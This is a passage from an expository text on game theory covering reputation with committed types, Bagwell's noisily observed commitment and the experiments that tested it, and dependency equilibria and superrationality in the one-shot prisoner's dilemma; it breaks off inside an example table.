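Unlike Ruth and Colin, who know everything that has happened between them, traders in a large market may meet only once and know little about each other beyond gossip. Heller and Mohlin (2018) model this in *Observations on Cooperation* with a very large population in which everyone plays the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each time. Before choosing, each person sees a small random sample of the partner's past actions toward others. A few people are committed types, and at least one of their rules mixes cooperation with defection, so every possible sample has positive probability. Heller and Mohlin then let the share of committed types shrink to 0 and ask which equilibria survive in the limit.

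Without committed types, full cooperation would be possible in any prisoner's dilemma. In some of these equilibria, people are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so they are willing to respond to a partner's record in whatever way the equilibrium requires. In others, a single defection spreads through the population by contagion. Even a few committed types destroy both kinds of equilibrium. When they are present, a partner's record helps predict what the partner will do now, so people are no longer indifferent, and a player who always defects sets off the contagion.

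What is possible instead depends on when defection is most tempting. Let g be the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and l the gain from defecting against a defector. Heller and Mohlin call the dilemma offensive if g is greater than l and defensive if g is less than l. They prove two main theorems:

- In an offensive dilemma, universal defection is the only equilibrium that survives, however many actions people see. (The theorem assumes that committed types don't all behave exactly like everyone else.)
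- In a defensive dilemma, full cooperation can also survive if people see at least two actions. Everyone cooperates after seeing no defections and defects after seeing two or more. After seeing exactly one, ordinary people defect with some probability between 0 and 1.

The first theorem holds because defecting damages a player's reputation equally whoever the partner is. In an offensive dilemma, the immediate gain from defecting is larger against a partner who is likely to cooperate. So anyone willing to cooperate with a partner with a clean record has even more reason to cooperate with one with a bad record. Nobody then punishes defectors, so a player loses nothing by defecting.

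An example shows how the second theorem works. Everyone sees two actions, and committed types cooperate or defect with equal probability. In Heller and Mohlin's illustration, one sixth of ordinary people defect after seeing a single defection, and the rest defect only after seeing two. These proportions form an equilibrium if, for instance, mutual cooperation is worth 1, mutual defection is worth 0, g is 1 and l is 3:

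| Defections seen | Partner is committed | Partner will defect | Average gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | almost never | almost never | 1 |
| **1** | 1/3 | 1/6 | 4/3 |
| **2** | almost always | 1/2 | 2 |

Each defection reduces the defector's later payoffs by 4/3 on average, because an average of two future partners see it, a sixth of them respond by defecting, and the original defector loses 4 each time. So a player does best to cooperate after seeing no defections and to defect after seeing two. After seeing one, both choices are equally good.

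The one third in the table doesn't depend on how rare committed types are. When they become ten times rarer, so do the ordinary people who have defected in response to a bad record, and the ratio stays the same. The error probability e cancelled in the same way for the reciprocator and the opportunist, but here the equilibrium determines the ratio, which was missing there.

The ratio does depend on the payoffs. If g is 4 and l is 8, a quarter of ordinary people must defect after seeing one defection, and only a quarter of partners with one visible defection are committed. One visible defection is then weaker evidence of a committed type, because more ordinary people have a defection on their records.

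In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, g and l are both 1, so it lies on the border and neither theorem applies. Cooperation becomes possible in every prisoner's dilemma, including this one, if people see only how a partner treated cooperators, because they can then punish a defector without damaging their own records.

### Choosing the committed type

Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing the right small doubt, and thought game theory gave no way to tell which doubt to choose. Work on the prisoner's dilemma gave their suspicion some support. Besides players who might be bound to tit-for-tat, Kreps and colleagues considered players who might enjoy cooperating with a cooperator. In that case, both players defect throughout if only one player's payoffs are in doubt, but if both players' payoffs are in doubt, either long cooperation or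 defection is possible.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that in a long enough game between two players, some equilibrium with some committed type approximately yields any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than they could secure against a hostile opponent. The probability of the committed type can be arbitrarily small.

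For example, suppose Ruth and Colin each think there is a 1% chance that the other is committed to a lopsided arrangement in which Colin always cooperates and Ruth cooperates except in every third round. If either departs from this, a committed player defects from then on. With the original payoffs, Ruth averages 7/3 and Colin averages 4/3, which is better for him than the 1 he gets from mutual defection. Breaking the arrangement gains him at most 3 right away, while keeping to it gives him a 1% chance of an extra 1/3 per round for the rest of the game. That is enough to keep him cooperating until about 900 rounds from the end. If the 1% chance had been of a commitment to tit-for-tat instead, the two would have received equal shares.

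Neither type departs from the arrangement in the early rounds, so Fudenberg and Maskin also have to stipulate what players would believe after a departure. They assume that everyone would conclude that the player who departed was not committed.

Fudenberg and Maskin don't think this makes the approach useless, since one can argue for or against an equilibrium by asking whether the committed type behind it is believable. Tit-for-tat is simpler than a rule about every third round, and Kreps and colleagues note that it won Robert Axelrod's repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament. But that win shows that tit-for-tat did well against the other entries, not that Colin is likely to meet someone who can play nothing else.

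The objection is much weaker against the other two results. The limit on surprises requires only that the useful committed type have positive probability, even if other types are present. A chain store that might be tough, generous or erratic still has to fight at most three times if the chance that it always fights is 0.1. Heller and Mohlin's theorem about offensive dilemmas holds for almost any set of committed types, and most of their cooperative equilibria remain equilibria whichever types are present. The choice of type matters most when two long-lived players each have a reputation to protect, because both would then prefer many arrangements to mutual defection, and a different committed type can support each one.

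## Commitment that the other side observes with error

In the chain-store game, every entrant knows exactly what the store did in earlier towns. A commitment usually needs to be visible in this way, because it can't influence people who don't know about it. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even a slight chance that the other side will misread the commitment eliminates the advantage of moving first.

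His example has a leader, who moves first, and a follower. Each chooses S or C, named after the economists Heinrich von Stackelberg and Antoine Augustin Cournot, who studied competition between two firms. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower does best by matching the leader. The leader gets 1 more from C than from S, whatever the follower does. If they choose at the same time, the leader therefore plays C, the follower plays C too, and both get 4. But if the follower sees the leader's choice first, the leader can get 5 by playing S, because the follower will match it.

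### A signal that must be a mistake

Now suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's choice, which is wrong with probability e. The leader's plan to play S then fails:

1. In an equilibrium where the leader plays S for certain, the follower gives C probability 0.
2. If she gets a signal of C, she must conclude that the signal is wrong, so she plays S.
3. She therefore plays S whatever the signal.
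4. The leader can now switch to C and get 6 instead of 5, so this was not an equilibrium after all.

If the leader plays C for certain, the follower again ignores the signal and plays C, so the leader has no reason to switch. This is the only pure equilibrium, meaning one in which neither player randomizes. The argument doesn't depend on the size of e, so an error rate of one in a trillion has the same effect as one in ten. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) summarizes Bagwell's general result that, if the follower always has a single best reply, the game with noise has exactly the same pure equilibria as the game in which both players move at once.

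Bayes' rule never gives 0/0 here. A signal of C has probability e when the leader plays S, so the follower can calculate:

P(leader played C | signal C) = 0 · (1 − e) / (0 · (1 − e) + 1 · e) = 0.

In the beer-quiche game, B sees the unexpected breakfast and has to explain it. In Bagwell's game, the follower can attribute anything she sees to a faulty signal, so she learns nothing even if the leader takes an action to which she gives probability 0.

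Noise also makes an otherwise empty threat credible. Savani and von Stengel (2014), in *Game Theory Explorer*, point out that even with perfect observation there is an equilibrium in which the follower always plays C, and so the leader does too. Subgame perfection rules it out, because the follower would rather play S once she had seen the leader play S. With noise she never knows that he has played S, so no subgame starts there and subgame perfection no longer rules out the equilibrium.

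### Playing C one time in a hundred

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomize. His game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small. (Bagwell had worked out the mixed equilibria of his example himself, but he put the emphasis on pure ones.)

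In this equilibrium, the leader plays C just often enough to make the follower take a signal of C seriously. She is indifferent between her two replies when she thinks he is equally likely to have played S or C. If he plays S with probability p, that happens after a signal of C when

p · e = (1 − p) · (1 − e), which gives p = 1 − e.

When the error rate is 1%, he plays S 99% of the time, so half the signals of C are errors.

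The leader must also be willing to randomize. Suppose the follower answers a signal of S with S, and a signal of C with S with probability x. His expected payoffs are

- from S: 5 − 2e(1 − x)
- from C: 4 + 2e + 2x(1 − e)

These are equal when x = (1 − 4e) / (2(1 − 2e)), which leads to the following results:

| Error rate | Leader plays S | Follower answers signal C with S | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
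| **0.1%** | 99.9% | 49.9% | 4.999 |
| **1%** | 99% | 49.0% | 4.990 |
| **10%** | 90% | 37.5% | 4.875 |

The leader loses very little of his advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed that the equilibrium survives as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time. (A signal that is wrong at least three quarters of the time works too, since the follower can reverse it.)

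At an error rate of 1%, the game has two other equilibria: Bagwell's, where the leader gets 4, and one where he plays S only 1% of the time and gets 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens also applied a theory for choosing among equilibria, which selects the one where he gets 4.99. For games with more players, *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) showed that at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise is approximately an equilibrium outcome when the noise is small. This result can fail for special combinations of payoffs.

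As the error rate shrinks to 0, the probability that the leader plays S approaches 1, as in the subgame perfect equilibrium with perfect observation. But the follower's reply to C approaches a coin flip, whereas with perfect observation she would certainly answer C with C. In the limit, the two solutions therefore lead to the same actions but differ in how she would respond to C, which the leader plays with probability 0. A coin flip is just enough to deter him from playing C, since C would then bring him 5 on average, the same as S.

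The leader gets 4.99 from either action, so his own payoffs give him no reason to play C exactly one time in a hundred. But if he never played C, the follower would stop believing signals of C, and the leader would then want to play C.

### Being surer of the leader than of the signal

The leader doesn't have to randomize if the follower is unsure what kind of leader he is. Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, studied noisy observation when the leader has private information about himself. According to Kim, in *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, Maggi found that the leader's advantage returns if this information doesn't directly affect the follower's payoff. If it does, the advantage may or may not return, because the follower then also learns something about her own payoff from the leader's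 choice.

A simple version with committed types shows how this can work. Suppose 2% of leaders always play C, because of costs that don't concern the follower, and the error rate is 1%. If all other leaders play S, a signal of C is real with probability

0.02 · 0.99 / (0.02 · 0.99 + 0.98 · 0.01) ≈ 0.67.

The follower therefore answers it with C. An ordinary leader gets 4.98 from S and 4.02 from C, so he plays S, and nobody randomizes.

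Bagwell's equilibrium survives in this version, because if ordinary leaders also play C, a signal of S is still certain to be wrong. It disappears if another 2% of leaders always play S. The follower then thinks each action has at least a 2% chance before she sees the signal, so she always believes the signal, and ordinary leaders do best by playing S. The same happens if leaders have no fixed types but play the action they didn't intend 2% of the time.

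The result depends on which of two small probabilities is larger, the chance that the leader does something unexpected or the chance that the signal is wrong. Both can shrink to 0 without determining which is larger, as with the ratio k for the reciprocator and the opportunist. Bagwell's argument requires the follower to be surer of the leader's choice than of her own observation. This is hard to believe for the tiny error rates that make the result surprising, such as one in a trillion, since she can hardly be that sure of what anyone will do. It is easier to believe when the signal is wrong 10% of the time and she understands the leader's incentives well.

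Kim goes further and relaxes Bayes' rule. Suppose a worker's output falls short of his effort only once in 10,000 times, and his employer sees less output than the effort she expects would normally produce. In standard equilibrium theory, she must blame bad luck, but Kim thinks it more reasonable to suspect that the worker shirked. He proposes that a player need not apply Bayes' rule to a signal whose probability, given the expected action, is below some small threshold. In Bagwell's game, the follower may then believe a signal of C, and the leader can commit to S again.

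This proposal restores the leader's advantage only if the error rate is below the threshold, and Bagwell's equilibrium also remains possible. Kim's suspicious employer doesn't need a new rule either. If she had thought beforehand that the worker might shirk one time in a thousand, she would already conclude by Bayes' rule that he probably had shirked. Her earlier certainty seems unreasonable, and one can drop it without changing how she learns from evidence.

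### Paying to look

A similar difficulty arises when the follower can observe the leader perfectly, but only at a small cost. If she is certain that he will play S, she has no reason to pay, and if she doesn't look, he can safely play C. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games with such a cost, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower couldn't observe the leader at all. The leader's advantage returns if players sometimes make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lower their payoff more, as in the model that fitted the centipede experiments.

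Randomizing also helps in Bagwell's two-action game. Suppose looking lowers the follower's payoff by 0.01. If the leader plays C 1% of the time, looking gains her 1 on those occasions, so she is indifferent between looking and playing S without looking. If she looks half the time, the leader gets 5 from S and an average of 5 from C (4 when she looks and 6 when she doesn't). He therefore keeps the whole value of his commitment. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds an equilibrium with the same property in contests where the second player can give up some payoff for a more precise signal.

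All these difficulties arise because the follower has to infer the leader's plan from evidence of a single act. Players who could read each other's plans directly, like the programs in a later section, would not need to infer them.

### An experiment with sealed envelopes

Huck and Müller ran an experiment on Bagwell's result at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. They used different payoffs, in German marks, but the same formulas give the mixed equilibrium. In each of three main sessions, 20 economics students were leaders and 20 were followers. They played five rounds, and nobody met the same opponent twice.

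In the noisy sessions, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker, put it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the opposite one on the outside. The follower read this signal, wrote down a reply and only then opened the envelope. The number of leaders who chose S, out of 20, was:

| Round | No errors | 1% errors | 10% errors |
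|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| **2** | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| **3** | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| **4** | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| **5** | 14 | 19 | 14 |

Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts no choices of S in the last two columns. Choices came closest to this prediction in the first round with 10% errors, but leaders then moved toward S. Huck and Müller ran another session at that error rate, with 11 pairs and ten rounds. Three leaders chose S in the first round, and nine did in each of the last three rounds.

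Surprisingly, leaders in the last round chose S less often without errors than with 1% errors. Huck and Müller think the students in the session without errors had understood the game by the second round and became bored. Leaders in that session chose C 23 times, and a bad experience with S could explain only three of those choices.

In Bagwell's equilibrium, followers ignore the signal and always play C. But in the noisy sessions, followers who saw the signal S played C in only 16 of 212 cases. Leaders apparently learned that followers trusted the signal, which made S the better choice.

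The evidence for the mixed equilibrium is weaker. The leaders' choices in the last round of the 1% session and of the ten-round session were statistically compatible with it, but few followers saw a signal of C in those rounds. Across all the noisy sessions in Huck and Müller's tables, followers answered 88 of 102 signals of C with C, or 86%. In the mixed equilibrium, they would do so only 51% of the time with 1% errors and 62.5% with 10% errors.

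These followers had good reason to believe what they saw. Only ten of the 102 signals were errors, because leaders often did play C, especially in early rounds. The experiment therefore didn't create the situation in Bagwell's argument, in which the follower is certain of S and then sees a signal of C. It suggests that such certainty is rare when people play with strangers, even after several rounds of practice.

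The published article, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), reports four versions of the game and again finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. Leaders might still have benefited simply because everyone knew they had moved first, as first movers seemed to in the experiment on burning money. Müller tested this in *The quality of the signal matters* and found that the quality of the signal, not knowledge of the order of moves, explained the results.

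## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma between similar players

Bagwell's follower learns about the leader's move from a noisy signal. Players who choose at the same time get no such signal, but some of them treat their own choice as evidence of what the other player will do. Suppose Ann plays the prisoner's dilemma from the first section once with Bob, who is very like her. They may be twins, or they may have learned to reason from the same teacher. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Ann believes that Bob will choose whatever she chooses. She expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates.

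Bonanno points out that Ann's choice is rational by the usual definition, because it is the best one given her preferences and beliefs. By the same definition, someone who is sure the world will end in December can rationally drop out of college and spend all her savings. So anyone who calls Ann irrational has to find fault with her belief.

Part of that belief concerns an action of probability zero. Once Ann has settled on cooperating and is certain that Bob will cooperate too, she gives her own defection probability 0. The probability that Bob cooperates given that she defects is then 0/0, but her choice depends on it. If that probability is q, she expects

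3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

from defecting and 2 from cooperating. Her reasoning therefore supports cooperation only if q is at most 1/2.

### Spohn's dependency equilibrium

In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) built an equilibrium concept around this kind of reasoning. He found it "highly disconcerting" that defection is the only choice standard theory allows rational players. He had thought of the concept 24 years earlier but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense.

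In an ordinary equilibrium, the players' choices are independent. Spohn instead starts with a joint distribution, which gives a probability to each combination of actions and allows any dependence between them. The expected payoff of each action is conditional on the player taking it, so her beliefs about the other player may change with the action she considers. By Spohn's first definition, a joint distribution is a dependency equilibrium if, for each player, no action has a higher conditional expected payoff than those she takes with positive probability.

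In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann expects 2a from cooperating and 1 + 2q from defecting, where a is the probability that Bob cooperates given that she does, and q is the probability that he cooperates given that she defects. Cooperating is at least as good if a exceeds q by at least 1/2. So her choice has to be strong evidence of his, but Bob doesn't have to be a perfect copy of her.

An older concept, Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, also allows dependence but doesn't lead to cooperation. In it, a mediator draws an outcome at random and tells each player only her own action. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. When Ann considers disobeying an instruction to cooperate, she keeps the belief about Bob that she formed on hearing it. Defecting still gains her 1, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium.

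The prisoner's dilemma has many dependency equilibria. In one family, each player cooperates with probability x. Bob cooperates with probability (1 + x)/2 if Ann does and x/2 if she doesn't. These two probabilities always differ by 1/2, so Ann's expected payoff is 1 + x whether she cooperates or defects. If x is 0.9, for example, Bob cooperates 95% of the time when Ann cooperates and 45% of the time when she defects, and her expected payoff is 1.9 either way.

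A second family is lopsided. At its extreme, three outcomes have probability 1/3 each: both cooperate, only Ann cooperates, or both defect. Ann's average payoff is then 1 and Bob's is 2, and each player expects the same payoff from cooperating as from defecting.

Spohn's first definition fails when both players are certain to cooperate, because it then requires probabilities conditional on defection, which has probability 0. He calls this a "technical flaw" and repairs it much as Selten did with trembles. Under his official definition, a distribution is a dependency equilibrium if some sequence of distributions that give every outcome positive probability converges to it, and the conditional payoffs along that sequence satisfy the equilibrium condition in the limit. Mutual cooperation meets this definition.

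### Shared errors and separate errors

Two sequences that converge to mutual cooperation show how much this repair leaves open. In the first, Ann and Bob usually make the same mistake. Both defect with probability e, and each defects alone with probability e². In the second, each defects with probability e, independently of the other. When e is 1%, the results are:

| | Shared errors | Separate errors |
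|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 98.98% | 98.01% |
| **Only Ann defects** | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| **Only Bob defects** | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| **Both defect** | 1% | 0.01% |
| **Bob cooperates, given that Ann defects** | 1% | 99% |
| **Ann's payoff from cooperating** | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| **Ann's payoff from defecting** | 1.02 | 2.98 |

As e shrinks to 0, both sequences converge to cooperation with probability 1, and Ann's payoff from cooperating approaches 2 in each. But her payoff from defecting approaches 1 if the errors are shared and 3 if they are separate.

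The probability q is the share of Ann's defections that she would commit alone. It is at most 1/2 if joint defections are at least as likely as lone defections by Ann. Like the ratio k for the reciprocator and the opportunist, q depends on how likely one mistake is relative to another, even though both have probability zero.

The limit does not preserve this ratio. In ordinary probability theory, an event with probability 0 or 1 is independent of every other event, so players who are certain to cooperate look independent even if they are twins. In a later manuscript also called *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus similarly suggest that when every action in an ordinary equilibrium is certain, the apparent independence may hide the strongest possible dependence.

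### Choosing the sequence

Spohn's definition requires only that some suitable sequence exist. His proof that mutual cooperation qualifies mixes a large probability of mutual cooperation with a small probability of mutual defection, so by construction the players err together. The same method works for any outcome that is at least as good for both players as some ordinary equilibrium. The proof shows that cooperation would be best under some beliefs, but not that Ann has any reason to hold them.

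Such a permissive definition also allows bad outcomes. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Spohn and colleagues note that choosing differently is a dependency equilibrium here, because each player thinks that if she switched, the other would have switched too, and they would still fail to match.

Spohn and colleagues prove that no player in a dependency equilibrium can expect less than she could guarantee herself whatever the others did. In the prisoner's dilemma that guarantee is 1, which rules out an equilibrium where Ann is certain to cooperate alone. When each player has only two actions, this lower limit is the only restriction on which outcomes can be certain to occur in equilibrium.

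Others have run into the same problem. *MIRIx Stanford report* (2015), an account of a workshop attended by Jessica Taylor and five others, defines an "evidential equilibrium" using a similar limit and also uses mutual cooperation as an example. A commenter argued that an outcome would meet this definition if, for every alternative action, the other player had some response that made that action no better. Someone who replied took this as a sign that the definition was wrong and proposed allowing only equilibria in which every outcome has positive probability, together with the limits of such equilibria, but then decided that this seemed wrong too.

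Requiring the conditional payoffs to be right for every sequence would be too strict, because separate errors would rule out mutual cooperation and shared errors would rule out mutual defection. If players only make mistakes together, a player who cooperates by mistake should expect the other to cooperate too, and so to get 2 instead of 1. The dependency equilibria that would survive include those in Spohn's first family with x strictly between 0 and 1. In these, every outcome has positive probability, so the conditional payoffs are already defined.

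That family also approaches mutual cooperation as x approaches 1. The probability that Bob cooperates given that Ann defects is x/2, so q approaches 1/2. Nearby equilibria in which players defect with positive probability therefore give mutual cooperation some support, but Ann is indifferent between cooperating and defecting in all of them.

Portakal and Windisch study such limits with algebraic geometry in *Dependency Equilibria* (2024). They replace Spohn's inequality with an equation, which requires all of a player's actions to have the same conditional payoff in the limit. This would exclude some ordinary equilibria. In the battle of the sexes, one friend gets 3 when both go to the concert but at most 1 if she goes to the match, so no conditional probabilities can make her payoffs from the two actions equal.

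To get around this, Portakal and Windisch allow the points in the sequence to be numbers that aren't probabilities, including complex numbers. Lone cooperation then counts as an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. A lone cooperator gets 0, so defecting must also be worth 0. Defecting is worth 1 + 2q, so q, the other player's "probability" of cooperating, would have to be −1/2. The change helps in studying the equations, but it can't explain why a player would cooperate, because nobody could hold the beliefs in such a sequence.

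### Entangled beliefs

Spohn and colleagues also give a definition without sequences, using basic conditional probabilities or ranked lists of theories like those in the first section. For example, Ann's primary theory may be that both players cooperate, and her secondary theory that both defect. Her beliefs then explicitly include the missing probability. They call such beliefs entangled, a term unrelated here to quantum physics.

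They prove that if players know each other's conditional beliefs, share them, and know that everyone maximizes conditional expected payoff, those beliefs form a dependency equilibrium. The proof is short, as they acknowledge, and the result depends mostly on the assumption that the players share their conditional beliefs. Ann and Bob have to agree on what Ann's defection would show about Bob, even though neither expects her to defect.

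People might learn such beliefs from experience. Spohn and colleagues suggest that a player could record how often each combination of actions occurs, rather than only how often others choose each action. If defectors had usually met defectors, she would see this in her record. But if all players had always cooperated, the record would contain no defections, and dividing by their number would give 0/0 again. She can estimate q only if some players have defected and the pattern of their defections would also apply to her own.

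People do tend to expect others to choose as they do. Spohn and colleagues cite early work on this "false consensus effect" by Lee Ross and others, and a later experiment by Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant that confirmed it. Economists usually treat the effect as a psychological error. Spohn and colleagues think experiments often can't distinguish dependency equilibria from rival explanations of the same behaviour. The evidence therefore shows that some people have beliefs like Ann's, but not whether they are right to act on them.

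### The independence condition

The usual objection to Ann's reasoning is that Bob chooses without knowing what she has chosen, so changing her choice can't change his. Bonanno expresses this as a condition on beliefs, under which Ann must consider the same actions by Bob possible whatever she supposes she does herself. If she is certain that Bob will cooperate, she must stay certain when she imagines defecting, so q is 1 and defecting is worth 3.

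Bonanno traces the idea to William Harper and Stalnaker. Harper regarded causal independence as part of what it means to represent a game as a table of simultaneous choices, and Stalnaker held that one player's choice in such a game can't influence the others' beliefs or actions. Aumann's definition of a rational choice implicitly assumes the condition, because it compares all of a player's actions using her actual beliefs about the others.

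A few writers have made the assumption explicit. Hyun Song Shin built it into his measure of which situations are closest to the actual one, so that in the closest situation where Ann defects, she has the same beliefs about Bob as she actually has. A player is then rational on Shin's account exactly when she is rational on Aumann's.

Oliver Board instead asked what Ann believes would happen if she acted differently, without assuming an answer. On his definition, cooperating can be rational if she believes, even wrongly, that Bob would defect if she did. Board proved that his definition agrees with Aumann's exactly when players believe that the others' choices would stay the same if they themselves chose differently.

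Under Eduardo Zambrano's definition, beliefs can also change, but Ann judges both actions by the new belief. She imagines defecting, asks what she would then believe about Bob, and compares cooperating with defecting given that belief. Defecting gives her a payoff 1 higher whatever she believes, so this comparison can't justify cooperation. A change of belief could justify it only if she judged each action by a different belief.

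### Why logic allows Ann's belief

Bonanno argues that logical coherence alone doesn't require independence. Under the standard principles for revising beliefs, someone should keep her beliefs and add a supposition if the two are compatible. But Ann is certain that she will cooperate, so the supposition that she defects contradicts her beliefs. In that case the principles require her to imagine some possible situation in which she defects, but they allow Bob to either cooperate or defect in it.

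It therefore helps her that her defection has probability zero, because she can then be certain that Bob will cooperate and still believe that he would have defected if she had. If she thought there was some chance that she would defect, and was certain that Bob would cooperate, coherence would require her to expect him to cooperate when she supposed that she defected.

Bonanno also notes that game theorists accept such beliefs when they are about other people. Aumann described a player who knows that two others went to the same business school but not what the school teaches. This player may expect them to act alike without thinking that either influences the other. If an onlooker can treat Ann's choice as evidence of Bob's, it is hard to see why it would be incoherent for Ann to do the same. Bonanno concludes that her belief may be far-fetched but is not necessarily irrational.

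Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green looked for a case in which two players' choices had to match even though neither choice caused the other. They suggested an analogy with a quantum experiment in which measurements on two distant particles are correlated, although neither seems to affect the other. They thought this interpretation might be coherent but acknowledged that it may be controversial.

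Coherence doesn't settle what Ann should do, though. As in the example of Oswald and Kennedy, an onlooker who learns that Ann defected may conclude that Bob did too, while still thinking that Bob would have defected whatever she chose. Ann can also believe both, and she then has to decide which belief should guide her choice.

### A common cause

Spohn insists that Ann doesn't have to believe her choice affects Bob's. He relies on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. Spohn and colleagues point out that the criminals in the original story of the prisoner's dilemma have long worked together. Each one's beliefs and desires have had plenty of time to influence the other's, and these beliefs and desires now cause their choices.

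This account gives us a way to think about the missing ratio. Suppose Ann and Bob's shared history makes both of them cooperative, but there is a small chance c that it has made both suspicious instead, in which case both defect. There is also a small chance s that Ann defects through a slip of her own, while Bob cooperates. Ignoring the tiny chance of both, the probability that Bob cooperates given that Ann defects is

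q = s / (s + c).

If c is 1 in 100 and s is 1 in 1,000, q is about 0.09 and defecting is worth about 1.18. If the two values are swapped, q is about 0.91 and defecting is worth about 2.82. So a common cause supports cooperation only if it is at least as likely to have gone wrong as Ann is to slip on her own. This is plausible for twins who reason carefully, but much less so for two people who merely went to the same school.

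A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still recommend defection. By the time Ann chooses, their shared history has already made Bob cooperative or suspicious. Defecting gains her 1 in either case, so evidence about which case she is in gives her no reason to cooperate.

Spohn and colleagues consider a related objection, that a decision model should treat an action as an outside intervention, cut off from its normal causes. Such an action couldn't share a cause with Bob's. They reply that the agent's own beliefs and desires cause her actions, and that a model can include these causes. In their model, a player's state of mind determines what she does, and a dependency equilibrium is a pattern in which each player is content with the states of mind she might have.

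That seems to me a good reason to want to be a cooperative person among similar people, but not a reason to cooperate. Lewis made the same distinction against Gauthier when he accepted the policy of retaliation but rejected the act. In his defence, Spohn says that players are free to break the entanglement, in which case they defect. But if Ann can break it while Bob keeps to it, she gets 3. To rule this out, Spohn needs her decision to break it to be evidence that Bob will break it too, and the same dispute then arises about that decision. Spohn and colleagues say they don't need to take sides between causal and evidential decision theory, but a causal theorist can accept their account of the correlation and still reject the choice they base on it.

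### Players who can partly see each other's intentions

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass proposed another link between the players. According to Spohn and colleagues, the players in this proposal are "translucent", meaning that if one decided to switch actions, the others might notice and respond. Valerio Capraro and Halpern mention facial and bodily cues as one way this could happen. Unlike Spohn's common cause, this link is causal, so a causal decision theorist can count it as a reason to cooperate.

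A simple calculation shows how visible Ann's intentions would have to be. Suppose she thinks Bob will cooperate with probability b if she does. If she turned to defection, he would notice with probability t, in time to defect himself. She then expects 2b from cooperating and 1 + 2b(1 − t) from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good if

b · t ≥ 1/2.

If she is certain that Bob will cooperate, she should cooperate only if he has at least an even chance of noticing. If b is 0.8, t must be at least 0.625. If b is below 1/2, she should defect even if he is certain to notice.

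Bob might also misread an honest face. If he is ready to cooperate but wrongly suspects an honest Ann with probability f, she does best to cooperate only if t exceeds f by at least 1/2. This is the same gap of 50 percentage points as in Spohn's equilibrium, but here it measures how well Bob can tell an honest partner from a dishonest one. Close friends might manage this, but strangers at separate computers have no faces to read. (Programs that can read each other's code are the opposite extreme.)

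The calculation also assumes that Bob believes what he sees. If he is certain that Ann will cooperate, Bagwell's argument suggests that he should dismiss any sign of defection as his own misperception and cooperate anyway, so Ann could safely defect. Her translucence protects him only if he thinks defection is likely enough to take such a sign seriously.

Halpern and Pass use players' beliefs about what others would do after a switch, rather than a fixed chance that others notice it. They assume it is common knowledge that each player expects the others to remain rational even if she switched. Spohn and colleagues report that the resulting equilibria are the outcomes that give each player at least what she could guarantee herself once some irrational options are removed. Dependency equilibria have a similar lower limit, although the two theories start from different ideas of rational choice.

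### Superrationality and perfect prediction

Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that ideal reasoners can cooperate without a shared past or seeing each other's faces. If a problem has a rational answer, every perfect reasoner will reach it. Both players in the prisoner's dilemma face the same problem, so either all such players cooperate or all defect. Mutual cooperation is better, so they cooperate. Hofstadter called this superrationality. Spohn discusses an earlier version by the philosopher Lawrence Davis and agrees with its conclusion, but objects that mutual defection also fits the premise that similar players act alike. The argument needs a theory of rationality to explain why the better of the two outcomes is the rational one.

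A superrational player can imagine defecting in two ways. Ann may suppose that reason dictates defection, in which case Bob defects too. This is the shared error again. Or she may suppose that reason dictates cooperation and that she has failed to follow it, in which case Bob still cooperates. This is the separate error. If cooperation is the rational answer, the second supposition changes less about the world, because it changes only Ann and not what reason dictates.

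In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) rules out the second supposition by assuming that players are rational and know each other's actions in every possible world, including worlds that never come about. If Ann had defected, Bob would have predicted it and responded rationally. Fourny calls the result the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium and extends it to asymmetric games, provided that no player is indifferent between two outcomes.

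The method repeatedly deletes outcomes that give some player less than she could guarantee herself, using only the outcomes that remain. In the prisoner's dilemma it takes two rounds:

1. Each player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting. A lone cooperator gets 0, so the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates drop out.
2. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain. A player who cooperates is now sure of 2, so mutual defection, which pays 1, drops out as well.

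Unlike ordinary dominance reasoning, the second step deletes combinations of actions rather than individual actions. Ann can therefore no longer consider defecting while Bob cooperates, the combination that made defection attractive.

Fourny's example of a game that isn't symmetric has three actions for each player (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
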